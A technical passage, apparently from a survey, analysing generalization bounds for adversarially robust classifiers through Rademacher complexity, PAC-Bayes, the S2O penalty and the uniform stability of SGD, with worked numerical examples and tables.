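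Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random digits, ten times for each setting, and found that a heavier penalty on the absolute values of the weights reduced the robust gap. A four-layer network trained on all of MNIST gave the same result. They also compared images of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, rescaled so that every image kept its Euclidean length, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. This second experiment is partly a test of the attack radius ρ, because they enlarged an image by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2, while the attacker could still move each pixel by ρ. If a classifier gives those four pixels equal weights, the enlargement is equivalent to doubling ρ on the original image.

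### Why deep networks have no such formula

The worst input perturbation for a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights. In a ReLU network, it also depends on which hidden units are active, and the perturbation itself switches units on and off, so there is no similarly simple formula for it.

Attacks also break the standard proof for deep networks. That proof goes layer by layer, holding the outputs of the earlier layers fixed on the training inputs and bounding what the next layer can add. Under attack, those outputs are not fixed, because changing any layer changes which input is most damaging. In a four-layer network, for example, the most damaging input for the first three layers is generally not the most damaging one for all four.

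The first attempts replaced a network's adversarial loss with an upper bound on it. Khim and Loh (2018), who studied the linear case at the same time as Yin and colleagues, used an upper bound that they called a tree transform. Yin and colleagues took networks with one hidden layer and used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution is an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. Their generalization bound grows only logarithmically with d when the first layer has a small ℓ1 norm. Both results bound robust error on new data in terms of the substitute's training loss, but they don't bound the difference between adversarial loss on new data and on training data.

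Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) directly bounded the true adversarial loss for two-layer networks. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) counted the functions needed to approximate every adversarial loss in the class. Their method places a grid over functions instead of parameters. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) judged the bounds from this method notably larger than those for ordinary training.

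### A bound for any depth, and the parameter count inside it

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, presented the first bound on the true adversarial loss for networks of any depth. Their proof compares two networks without locating either one's worst perturbation. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the losses of the two networks on the same example, let δ₁ and δ₂ be their worst perturbations, and suppose the first network has the higher worst loss. Since δ₂ is the worst choice for the second network, δ₁ does it no more harm than δ₂ does, so

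$$\ell_1(x+\delta_1) - \ell_2(x+\delta_2) \le \ell_1(x+\delta_1) - \ell_2(x+\delta_1).$$

On the right, both networks receive the same input, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. Its length is at most B_x + ρ, where B_x is the length of the longest training input.

The common input still depends on every layer, so the layer-by-layer proof remains out of reach. Xiao and colleagues instead lay a grid over the weight matrices themselves. Take a ReLU network with k layers of widths m₁, …, m_k, with m₀ = d. Let the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of its summed squared weights, be at most M_j. For two classes, Euclidean attacks and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of score, they proved

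$$\mathfrak{R}_S \le \frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,(B_x+\rho)\,\sqrt{\ln(3k)\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j m_{j-1}}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k} M_j.$$

Xiao and colleagues summarize the effect of network size as order m√(k ln k), where m is the largest width. But layer j has m_j m_{j−1} weights, so the sum under the square root in their bound is the total number of weights, p. The bound is √(p/n) multiplied by norms and by 24√ln(3k). It depends on the number of parameters because the proof again uses a grid over them. The earlier two-layer bound of Awasthi and colleagues contains √(m₁d), the square root of the number of first-layer weights.

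With p, n and k from the reference run, the factors other than the norms and B_x + ρ multiply to about 1,600. For ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem multiplies by √d and measures B_x by the largest pixel value, which adds a factor of 57. The bound depends on depth through the sum, the logarithm and the product of norms.

Nobody has shown that this dependence on size is necessary. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (B_x + ρ)∏M_j/√n for some activation function and dataset, and it contains no width and no depth factor outside the product. They describe their upper bound as comparable to bounds for ordinary training. It is comparable to one older bound, whose size factor can reach k^(3/2)m in the worst case, but not to the bound they quote from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), which contains √k but no width.

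They then checked whether the norms track the gap, using 88 networks of the VGG family (plain convolutional networks without skip connections) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network they divided the product of norms by the margin γ. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and they took the 5th percentile over the training set. Adversarially trained networks consistently had the larger ratio. The VGG-19 results on CIFAR-10 were:

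| Training | Error measured on | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean images | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Adversarial | clean images | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked images | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since the network with larger norms has the larger gap. The last two rows use the same weights, so the norms cannot explain why the gap more than doubles under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the factor containing the radius. But with pixel values up to 1, a radius of 8/255 raises B_x + ρ by only 3%. Their factor otherwise differs from the ordinary one only in width and logarithm terms, which do not appear in their lower bound.

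Stronger weight decay lowered both the norms and the gap but made the training data harder to fit, and training failed completely at a strength of 0.01. The bounds exceeded 10⁹ on CIFAR-10.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") concern a distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a distribution P over parameter vectors, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution Q, called the posterior, typically the learned weights θ plus Gaussian noise. The price of learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is zero when training has changed nothing. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − q every Q satisfies

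$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\,R_D(\theta') \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\,R_S(\theta') + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/q)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the adversarial one.

Suppose P and Q are both Gaussian with standard deviation ν in every coordinate, P centred on θ₀ and Q on θ. The divergence is ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2ν²), which does not contain p. It depends on how far training moved the weights relative to the noise they can tolerate.

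The bound can still depend on the number of parameters p through ν. Noise of standard deviation ν in each of p coordinates has a length of about ν√p, so a larger network may need smaller noise per weight to keep working. On the reference run, the second term stays below 1 only if the divergence is below about 6,250, which means training can move the weights by at most 112ν. The noise has a length of about 6,800ν, so the network has to keep its robust training accuracy under random noise about 60 times as long as that maximum distance. This is more feasible than the ratio suggests, because noise in a random direction does far less harm than an equally long step in a chosen direction.

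### The spectrally normalized bound

People usually deploy one fixed network rather than a distribution over networks. To cover a fixed network, the proof needs noise too weak to change its decisions. For ordinary training, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) required that, with probability at least one half, the noise change the scores by less than a fixed fraction of γ on every input.

The PAC-Bayes argument does not extend directly to adversarial training, because adding noise to the weights also changes the worst perturbation. The noisy and original networks therefore receive different inputs, and their scores may differ greatly. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) controlled this difference by assuming that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least κ everywhere near the data. Their bound contains ρ/κ, so it goes to infinity as κ goes to zero. It also covers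 only particular attacks, such as a single gradient step.

Xiao and colleagues avoided the assumption by comparing robust margins, each being the lowest value that an attacker can force on the difference between two class scores. A robust margin is the minimum of a single number over the permitted perturbations. The argument that compares two networks at a common input therefore applies to it, with a minimum in place of a maximum. If noise adds a matrix U_j to each weight matrix W_j, every robust margin changes by at most

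$$2e\,(B_x+\rho)\,\prod_{l=1}^{k}\|W_l\|_2\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|U_j\|_2}{\|W_j\|_2}.$$

The rest follows the proof for ordinary training. The main steps, for k layers of width at most m, are these:

1. Rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm. A ReLU network computes the same function when one layer grows by a factor and another shrinks by it.
2. A random m × m matrix with entries of standard deviation ν has a spectral norm of at most about ν√(m ln(km)), so the k noise terms together contribute about k times that.
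3. Choose the largest ν for which the robust margins change by less than γ/2.
4. Insert this ν into the divergence, whose numerator is the sum of all squared weights.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − q, every network satisfies

$$R_D^{0}(\theta) - R_S^{\gamma}(\theta) \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B_x+\rho)^2k^2m\ln(km)\,\Phi + \ln(kn/q)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\|W_j\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2}.$$

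Here R_D⁰ is the robust error on new data, and R_S^γ is the share of training examples whose robust margin is γ or less. A larger γ shrinks the right-hand side but counts more training examples as errors.

Apart from the logarithm, the explicit factors after the square root are k for depth and √m for width. Each ratio ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂² lies between 1, when a single direction dominates the matrix, and m, when the matrix stretches all directions equally. The network's size therefore contributes k^(3/2)√m when every ratio is 1 and k^(3/2)m when every ratio is m. Since a network with k square layers has p = km² weights, the latter equals k√p. Although p does not appear in the bound, the bound grows at least as fast as the parameter-counting bound when the matrices have no dominant direction.

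With ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds were artefacts of the proofs, and that the larger robust gap probably comes from larger norms and smaller margins. The VGG networks they trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did have much larger Φ after adversarial training. The first conclusion follows from the theorem, but the second has less support, because the two bounds can have the same form while both exceed the true gaps by many orders of magnitude.

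### How the product of norms grows with depth

The product in Φ has one factor per layer. After the square root, the bound is proportional to the product of the spectral norms themselves. The table shows this product for the case where every layer has the same norm.

| Spectral norm of each layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 26 |
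| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 3,300 | 970,000 |
| 2.0 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 17 billion |

Dividing all the weights by a constant does not tighten the bound. The scores, and therefore the margin, shrink by the same factor as the product of the weight norms, so the ratio in the bound stays the same.

The bound is vacuous even in the top row. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 4.7 for five layers of width 1,024, with all spectral norms equal to 1, one dominant direction in each matrix, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1, a negligible radius and 50,000 examples. For 34 layers of width 640 it is about 71, and spectral norms of 1.5 then raise it to about 69 million unless the margin grows too. Xiao and colleagues found values above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising given these figures.

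Skip connections make the bound larger. Each layer in a residual network adds its output to its input, so it can stretch a vector by up to ‖W_j‖₂ + 1. The version of the theorem for these networks replaces each spectral norm in Φ with this sum. A residual network with 34 layers of norm 1 therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table. If each norm were 0.1, the product would fall to 26. Stability bounds also contain constants that can grow in this way, and a later section reports measurements of them.

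### Penalizing correlated weights

These proofs use noise that is independent across weights. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restated the 2023 bound and extended it to correlated noise. Their bound adds a term −ln det R for each layer, where R is the correlation matrix of that layer's noise. It also replaces the explicit factors k²m with spectral norms of matrices that describe how the rows and columns of the noise vary together. They argue that training should therefore increase the determinants and decrease those spectral norms.

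But neither change can improve on the 2023 bound. The determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1, with equality only for independent noise, so −ln det R is never negative. The spectral norms are also smallest when the noise is independent, and the size factors are then k²m again. The analyst can always choose independent noise, so the extended bound is better read as the motivation for a training method.

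That method, second-order statistics optimization (S2O), adds a penalty to adversarial training, but several approximations separate this penalty from the theorem. Jin and colleagues estimate the correlations from the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They approximate this matrix by a product of two smaller ones and keep only the one that describes how the inputs to a layer vary together. They then normalize the inverse of that smaller matrix and penalize the squared entries of the result, on both clean and attacked images. They do this only for the last layer to save time.

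In their experiments it helped. The table shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with PGD run for 20 steps.

| Penalty strength | Clean test accuracy (%) | AutoAttack test accuracy (%) | PGD training accuracy (%) | PGD test accuracy (%) | PGD gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 47.1 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 48.5 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 48.3 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 |
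| 0.2 | 83.43 | 47.8 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 46.5 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 46.7 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 |

At a penalty strength of 0.1, the gap falls by 3.2 points, 2.3 of which come from higher test accuracy. The gap is smallest at 0.3, but two thirds of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than with plain adversarial training. The penalty makes each epoch about a fifth longer.

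Gains over stronger baselines were smaller. Jin and colleagues added the penalty to a wide residual network trained with TRADES and with adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against worst-case changes to the weights. Accuracy under PGD rose from 59.67% to 61.12%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 56.2% to 55.9%. For a network already trained on a million synthetic images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.0% to 61.4%.

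### Bounds for randomized networks

Much of the looseness in the spectral bound comes from requiring it to hold for a single fixed network. The noise must then be so weak that no robust margin changes much on any possible input, and the proof bounds that change by assuming that every layer amplifies it as much as possible. A bound on the randomized network needs neither step. The analyst can measure the robust training error under noise directly and choose the noise to balance that error against the divergence.

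Xiao and colleagues mention two works of this kind. Mustafa and colleagues (AISTATS 2024) gave a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on adversarial risk for stochastic neural networks, which draw their weights at random. Viallard and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on a majority vote, which classifies an input by the most common answer among many networks drawn from Q.

A bound on a randomized network applies only to a system that draws fresh weights for each prediction. The fixed network at the centre of the weight distribution may be more robust or less, and the bound does not show which. A majority vote over the networks gives a deterministic classifier, but with a weaker bound. If an attacker makes the vote wrong, at least half of the networks must be wrong on the same perturbed input, so the robust error of the vote is at most twice the average robust error of the networks. A bound of 0.4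 on the randomized network therefore becomes 0.8 for the vote, and any bound above 0.5 becomes vacuous.

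## Uniform stability and why the parameter count drops out

Stability measures how much the result of training would change if one training example were different. It is a property of the training procedure, whereas weight norms and PAC-Bayes divergences describe the trained network. If changing any single example has little effect, the network cannot have memorized its training set, so its loss on new examples must be close to its loss on training examples.

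### Two kinds of stability

The standard definition comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to algorithms that make random choices, such as the order of the training examples. An algorithm A has uniform stability s if, for every training set S, every set S′ that differs from S in one example, and every example z,

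$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S); z) - h(A(S'); z)\big]\,\big| \le s.$$

The expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices, and the bound s must hold for every pair of training sets that differ in one example and for every test point. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which changes s by at most a factor of 2.

The definition doesn't suit a loss that counts errors. A deterministic classifier's error on one example is 0 or 1, so s must also be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the training data have no effect. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore used a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value. This loss is never below the error, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate.

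Argument stability measures the change in the parameters instead, as the expected distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ between the two learned vectors. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

$$s \le L \cdot \mathbb{E}_A\,\|A(S) - A(S')\|.$$

Uniform stability does not imply argument stability. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but their parameter vectors can be far apart. Most proofs use argument stability anyway, because the distance between two parameter vectors can be tracked one training step at a time.

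### From stability to the gap

Let S contain the examples z₁, …, zₙ, let z′ be a fresh example from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. A(S) has not seen z′, so its expected loss on new data is E h(A(S); z′).
2. The expected training loss on the i-th example is E h(A(S); zᵢ). Since zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged, so it equals E h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′).
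3. Subtracting and averaging over i gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S)) - R_S(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S); z') - h(A(S^{(i)}); z')\big] \le s.$$

The sum compares two networks on the same example z′, which only one of them was trained on. The argument does not depend on the form of h, so it holds for the adversarial loss.

In the grid argument, the parameter count entered through a union bound over every network that training might pick. Here, step 2 exchanges two examples and reruns the algorithm, so the proof evaluates only networks that the algorithm returns and needs no supremum over θ or description of the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff chose this approach because an algorithm may not explore the whole class and the analyst may be unable to measure the class's size. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2001) had already noted that such bounds apply even when the VC dimension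 is infinite.

The parameter count can still return when someone bounds s for a particular algorithm.

### Stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss

Hardt and colleagues bounded s for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using one randomly chosen example at a time. Suppose that the loss on every example is convex in θ, has Lipschitz constant L, and is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit change of θ. Suppose also that no step size exceeds 2/β.

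Run SGD from the same starting point on S and on S′, and let both runs pick the same position in the training set at each step. With probability 1 − 1/n that position holds an example that the two sets share. Let u and v be the current parameters of the two runs and g the difference between their gradients on the shared example. After the step, the squared distance between the runs is

$$\|u-v\|^2 - 2\alpha\langle g, u-v\rangle + \alpha^2\|g\|^2 \le \|u-v\|^2 - \alpha\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}-\alpha\Big)\|g\|^2.$$

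The inequality uses a standard property of convex β-smooth functions, ⟨g, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β. The last term is never positive when α ≤ 2/β, so a step on a shared example does not move the runs farther apart.

With probability 1/n the position holds the example in which the sets differ. Each run then moves by at most αL, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. Adding up all T steps and multiplying by L gives

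$$\text{gap} \le s \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The vectors have p coordinates, but the proof uses only their lengths and inner products.

On the reference run the step sizes add up to 800, so with L = 1 the bound is 0.032, compared with 30 for the parameter-counting expression √(p/n). The schedule of Rice and colleagues, whose step sizes add up to about 4,100, would give 0.16. However, L = 1 is a convention rather than a measurement, and the bound grows with L², so on the reference run it exceeds 1 once L is above 5.6. The gap measured on a ResNet-18 is about 0.25, eight times the bound with L = 1. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a convex loss, because the loss of that network is not convex.

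Averaging the parameters over all steps halves the bound when the step size is constant. Strong convexity removes the bound's dependence on training time. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖θ‖². Each shared step brings the runs closer by a factor of 1 − αμ, so the separation caused by each differing step shrinks over time and the total stays bounded. Hardt and colleagues obtained s ≤ 2L²/(μn) for any number of steps, provided the step size is constant and at most 1/β and the parameters stay in a bounded region. On the reference run, this bound is smaller than the ordinary convex bound if μ exceeds 1/800.

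Lowering the training loss takes steps, however, and each step raises the stability bound. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues combined the stability bound with a classical bound on how closely SGD approaches the minimum. Let D₀ be the distance from the starting point to a minimizer of the training loss. With a suitable constant step size, the averaged parameters have an expected loss on new data of at most

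$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\theta R_S(\theta)\Big] + \frac{D_0L}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}.$$

For the n and T of the reference run, the second term is 0.0072 D₀L. It keeps falling as T grows because the suitable step size shrinks.

### Without convexity

If the loss is smooth but not convex, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the 80,000 steps of the reference run could multiply it by about 10³⁴⁵. Hardt and colleagues avoided this growth by using decaying step sizes, α_t ≤ c/t, and by observing that the runs are identical until SGD first picks the differing example.

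The probability that SGD has picked that example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If it has, the proof gives up and counts the largest possible change in loss, which is 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. If it has not, the runs start to separate only after t₀, when the steps are already small. With b = βc, the two cases together give

$$s \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2cL^2}{b\,(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{b}.$$

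A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice gives the non-convex theorem:

$$s \le \frac{b+1}{b\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{b}\big)^{1/(b+1)}.$$

The table evaluates it for the n and T of the reference run, with L = c = 1.

| Smoothness β | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

These values are for a schedule that hardly anyone would use. Steps of size 1/t add up to only about 12 over the 80,000 steps, compared with 800 for the constant step size of 0.01. For c/t to be at least 0.01 at every step, c would have to be 800, and the bound is then 1.6 even with β = 1.

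Training in batches makes the non-convex bound worse. With batches of 128, training first uses the differing example about 128 times sooner, so the first term becomes 128t₀/n while the second stays the same. In the earlier calculation with β = 1, this raises the bound from 0.016 to 0.18. Gradient descent on the full training set uses every example at the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it in the non-convex case.

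They also trained pairs of networks from the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between the parameters every 100 updates. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The runs separated faster when the differing example came at the start of training, which supports the idea that an identical early phase keeps the runs closer together. On ImageNet, model size affected the gap much less than step size did. All these experiments used ordinary training, so they show that the bounds are pessimistic in that setting, but not how pessimistic they are for adversarial training.

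### Bounds for a single training set

The results so far bound the gap only on average over training sets. People who tune several settings or choose a checkpoint by its measured loss need a bound that holds with high probability, because the run they select may be unusual. Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn an average into a probability, but it requires a nonnegative quantity, and the gap can be negative.

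Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality, by which a function of n independent examples is unlikely to be much more than c√n from its mean if changing one example moves it by at most c. Replacing one training example changes the gap by at most 2s + 1/n, so the gap is unlikely to exceed its mean by much more than s√n + 1/√n. This amount is small only if s is well below 1/√n, which is 0.0045 on the reference run.

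Later work reduced this loss. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) replaced s√n with √s. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improved this to s times logarithms. The proof alternates between splitting the dataset into blocks and narrowing the range of the loss, and repeating these steps produces a factor of log n. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) removed one of the logarithmic terms with a much shorter proof. It also showed that the probabilistic inequality behind its bound is tight up to a logarithm, which leaves open whether the bound itself is optimal for stable algorithms.

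The table sets all constants to 1 and takes s = 0.032, n = 50,000 and a failure probability of q = 0.01.

| Result | Year | Bound on the gap, without constants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2002 | (s√n + 1/√n) √ln(1/q) | 15 |
| Feldman and Vondrak | 2018 | (√s + 1/√n) √ln(1/q) | 0.39 |
| Feldman and Vondrák | 2019 | s ln n ln(n/q) + √(ln(1/q)/n) | 5.4 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | 2019 | s ln n ln(1/q) + √(ln(1/q)/n) | 1.6 |

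The two newest bounds have the best rate as n grows, but the 2018 bound is the smallest at this sample size. If s falls as 1/√n, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues becomes smaller than the 2018 bound at about 700,000 examples, still ignoring constants. Including the constants from their proof raises their bound at the current sample size from 1.6 to more than 200. Their theorem therefore does not turn an average gap of at most 0.032 into a useful guarantee for one training set of this size.

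These bounds apply to the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. For SGD on convex smooth losses, Feldman and Vondrák extended their bounds to a single run, adding at most another logarithmic factor.

### A convex problem that separates the two approaches

A stability bound can be small on a problem where every uniform convergence bound is large. Feldman and Vondrák cite convex problems from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010) and Feldman (2016) in which the best uniform convergence bound is worse than the stability bound for SGD by a factor of order √p. The following problem is in the style of Feldman's.

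Let θ range over the unit ball in p dimensions, and fix N = e^(p/16) unit vectors v₁, …, v_N such that no two have an inner product above 1/2. Such vectors exist because two random vectors with coordinates ±1/√p exceed 1/2 with probability at most e^(−p/8), and there are fewer than e^(p/8)/2 pairs. Each training example is a random subset J of the numbers 1 to N that contains each number with probability one half. The loss is

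$$\ell(\theta; J) = 64\sum_{i\in J}\max\big(0,\ \langle\theta, v_i\rangle - \tfrac{7}{8}\big)^2.$$

At most one term can be positive at any θ. If the inner products of θ with v_i and v_j were both above 7/8, then v_i + v_j would be longer than 7/4, but its length is at most √3. The loss is therefore convex and lies between 0 and 1, with L = 16 and β = 128 in every dimension. At θ = v_i, the loss is 1 if J contains i and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss of v_i is 1/2.

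A given number is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^(−n). If n is at most p/12, there are at least 2^n vectors, and with probability at least 63% some number i is missing from every subset. Its vector v_i then has a training loss of 0 and an expected loss of 1/2. Any bound that covers the whole ball must be at least 1/2 in that case, so uniform convergence requires more than p/12 examples. For a problem with the reference network's 46 million parameters, p/12 is 3.8 million examples. Restricting the bound to exact minimizers of the training loss doesn't reduce this requirement, because v_i is one of them.

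SGD avoids this difficulty. After each step, it projects the parameters back into the ball, which never increases the distance between two runs. The zero vector minimizes the training loss and lies within distance 1 of any starting point, so D₀ is at most 1. By the formula for the averaged parameters, the expected loss on new data after a single pass is at most 16√(3/n). With 76,800 examples, this bound is 0.1 for any p. A small penalty on ‖θ‖² also avoids the difficulty, because it makes the zero vector the only minimizer.

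The problem shows that a stability proof can succeed where no sharper measure of the function class's complexity would help. It is artificial, though, and does not show that uniform convergence must fail for neural networks.

### Worst cases and random labels

The expected gap equals the average effect of a swap on the loss at the swapped-in example. Uniform stability replaces this average with the largest effect over all datasets and examples. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this can make the condition too strong for large non-convex models.

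The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows how much the choice of average matters. Removing one of 50,000 training examples changes its prediction on a new input with probability at most 1/50,000. Its uniform stability is still trivial, because some inputs always have the removed example as their nearest neighbour. The average change on new inputs is also not enough to bound the generalization gap, because the proof uses the change on the swapped-in example, which the classifier always labels correctly after training on it and may have labelled wrongly before. That average does bound the difference between the test error and the leave-one-out error, which is measured by testing on each training example a classifier trained without it.

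Uniform stability takes the worst case over datasets, so gap ≤ s holds with the same s for every data distribution. This is also why Zhang, Bengio and colleagues object that uniform stability ignores the labels. Their small Inception network had a gap of 0.90 on random labels, so when the loss is the error rate, s must be at least about 0.90 on true labels too. Conversely, an algorithm with s = 0.032 could average at most about 13% training accuracy on random labels with ten classes. Uniform stability therefore cannot give small bounds for networks that memorize random labels unless the proof uses some property of the data.

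Ebtekar and colleagues give a related reason why no bound of this kind can guarantee low error. For an input outside the training set, every possible label is consistent with equally many target functions. An algorithm that uses only the training data cannot distinguish these functions, so it must do badly on some. Stability can keep training and test loss close, but whether both are low depends on how well the algorithm suits the data.

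One way to make the bound depend on the data is to measure gradients along the actual training run. Hardt and colleagues' theorems instead use constants L and β that hold for every example and every parameter vector the run might reach. If the weights are unbounded, a deep network may have no finite L. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) proves uniform stability for a different training method by keeping the parameters of wide networks in a bounded set, but its constants still depend on width and depth.

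The convex bound also grows with every step, even after the training loss has reached zero and the actual gradients have almost vanished. With L = 1, it becomes vacuous on the reference data when the step sizes add up to 25,000. Practical training usually adds momentum, which reuses part of the previous update. Hardt and colleagues left open how momentum affects stability, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies this question.

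Adversarial training preserves two of the convex theorem's assumptions. The adversarial loss is still convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, and it keeps the Lipschitz constant L, as in the grid argument. It is generally not smooth, because a small change in θ can change which perturbation is worst, so a step on a shared example may move the two runs further apart.

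## Why the worst-case loss breaks the usual stability proof

Hardt and colleagues' stability proof for convex losses requires the loss to be smooth, but the adversarial loss generally isn't. A model with one parameter shows why.

### The smallest example

Let the ordinary loss be ℓ(θ; x) = θx, where θ and x are single numbers. Its gradient in θ is x for every θ, so it is β-smooth with β = 0. An attacker who can move x by up to ρ chooses δ = ρ when θ is positive and δ = −ρ when θ is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore

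$$h(\theta; x) = \max_{|\delta|\le\rho}\theta(x+\delta) = \theta x + \rho|\theta|.$$

This worst-case loss has gradient x + ρ for θ > 0 and x − ρ for θ < 0. The gradients at two points on opposite sides of zero differ by 2ρ however close the points are, so the loss is not β-smooth for any finite β.

Suppose two SGD runs are at u = 0.00001 and v = −0.00001, and both take a step on the same example, x = 0. With the ordinary loss, neither run moves. With the adversarial loss at ρ = 8/255 and α = 0.01, each run moves by αρ ≈ 0.00031 towards zero and overshoots. They end at about −0.0003 and 0.0003, thirty times as far apart as before. A nonzero x would shift both runs equally and leave the distance unchanged.

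The proof for smooth losses fails at the inequality ⟨g, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, where g is the difference between the two gradients. Here g = 2ρ ≈ 0.063 and u − v = 0.00002, so the inequality holds only if β is at least 3,100. The theorem would then allow step sizes only up to 0.00064, and this limit falls to zero as the runs approach each other. Convexity still guarantees that ⟨g, u − v⟩ is not negative, but that is not enough to cancel the term α²‖g‖² in the squared distance.

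In one dimension, the theorem's conclusion holds even without smoothness. When both runs step on the same example and the loss is convex, the distance between them can increase only if they cross, and after crossing they are at most 2αL apart. The first step on the differing example can already put them that far apart, so the expected distance after T steps is still at most 2αLT/n. Kinks can keep increasing the distance only if they push the runs apart in many different directions, which takes many parameters.

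### When the loss is strongly concave in the input

The gradient jumped because the worst perturbation jumped from −ρ to ρ. If the worst perturbation moved gradually as θ changed, the adversarial loss would be smooth. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives a condition that guarantees this. The paper studies minimax problems in general, including an algorithm that solves the inner maximization exactly before every step on the parameters, as adversarial training with a perfect attack does.

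They assume that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the perturbation δ, meaning that it stays concave after adding (μ/2)‖δ‖², and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in θ and δ together. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂.

1. A strongly concave function has only one maximizer on a convex set, so δ₁ and δ₂ are unique.
2. At θ₁, moving from δ₁ to δ₂ changes the gradient in δ by at least μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖.
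3. Since δ₂ is optimal at θ₂, this change can only come from the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, which changes the gradient by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The worst perturbation therefore moves by at most κ = β/μ per unit change of θ.
4. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the adversarial loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. It changes by at most β√(1 + κ²) per unit change of θ.

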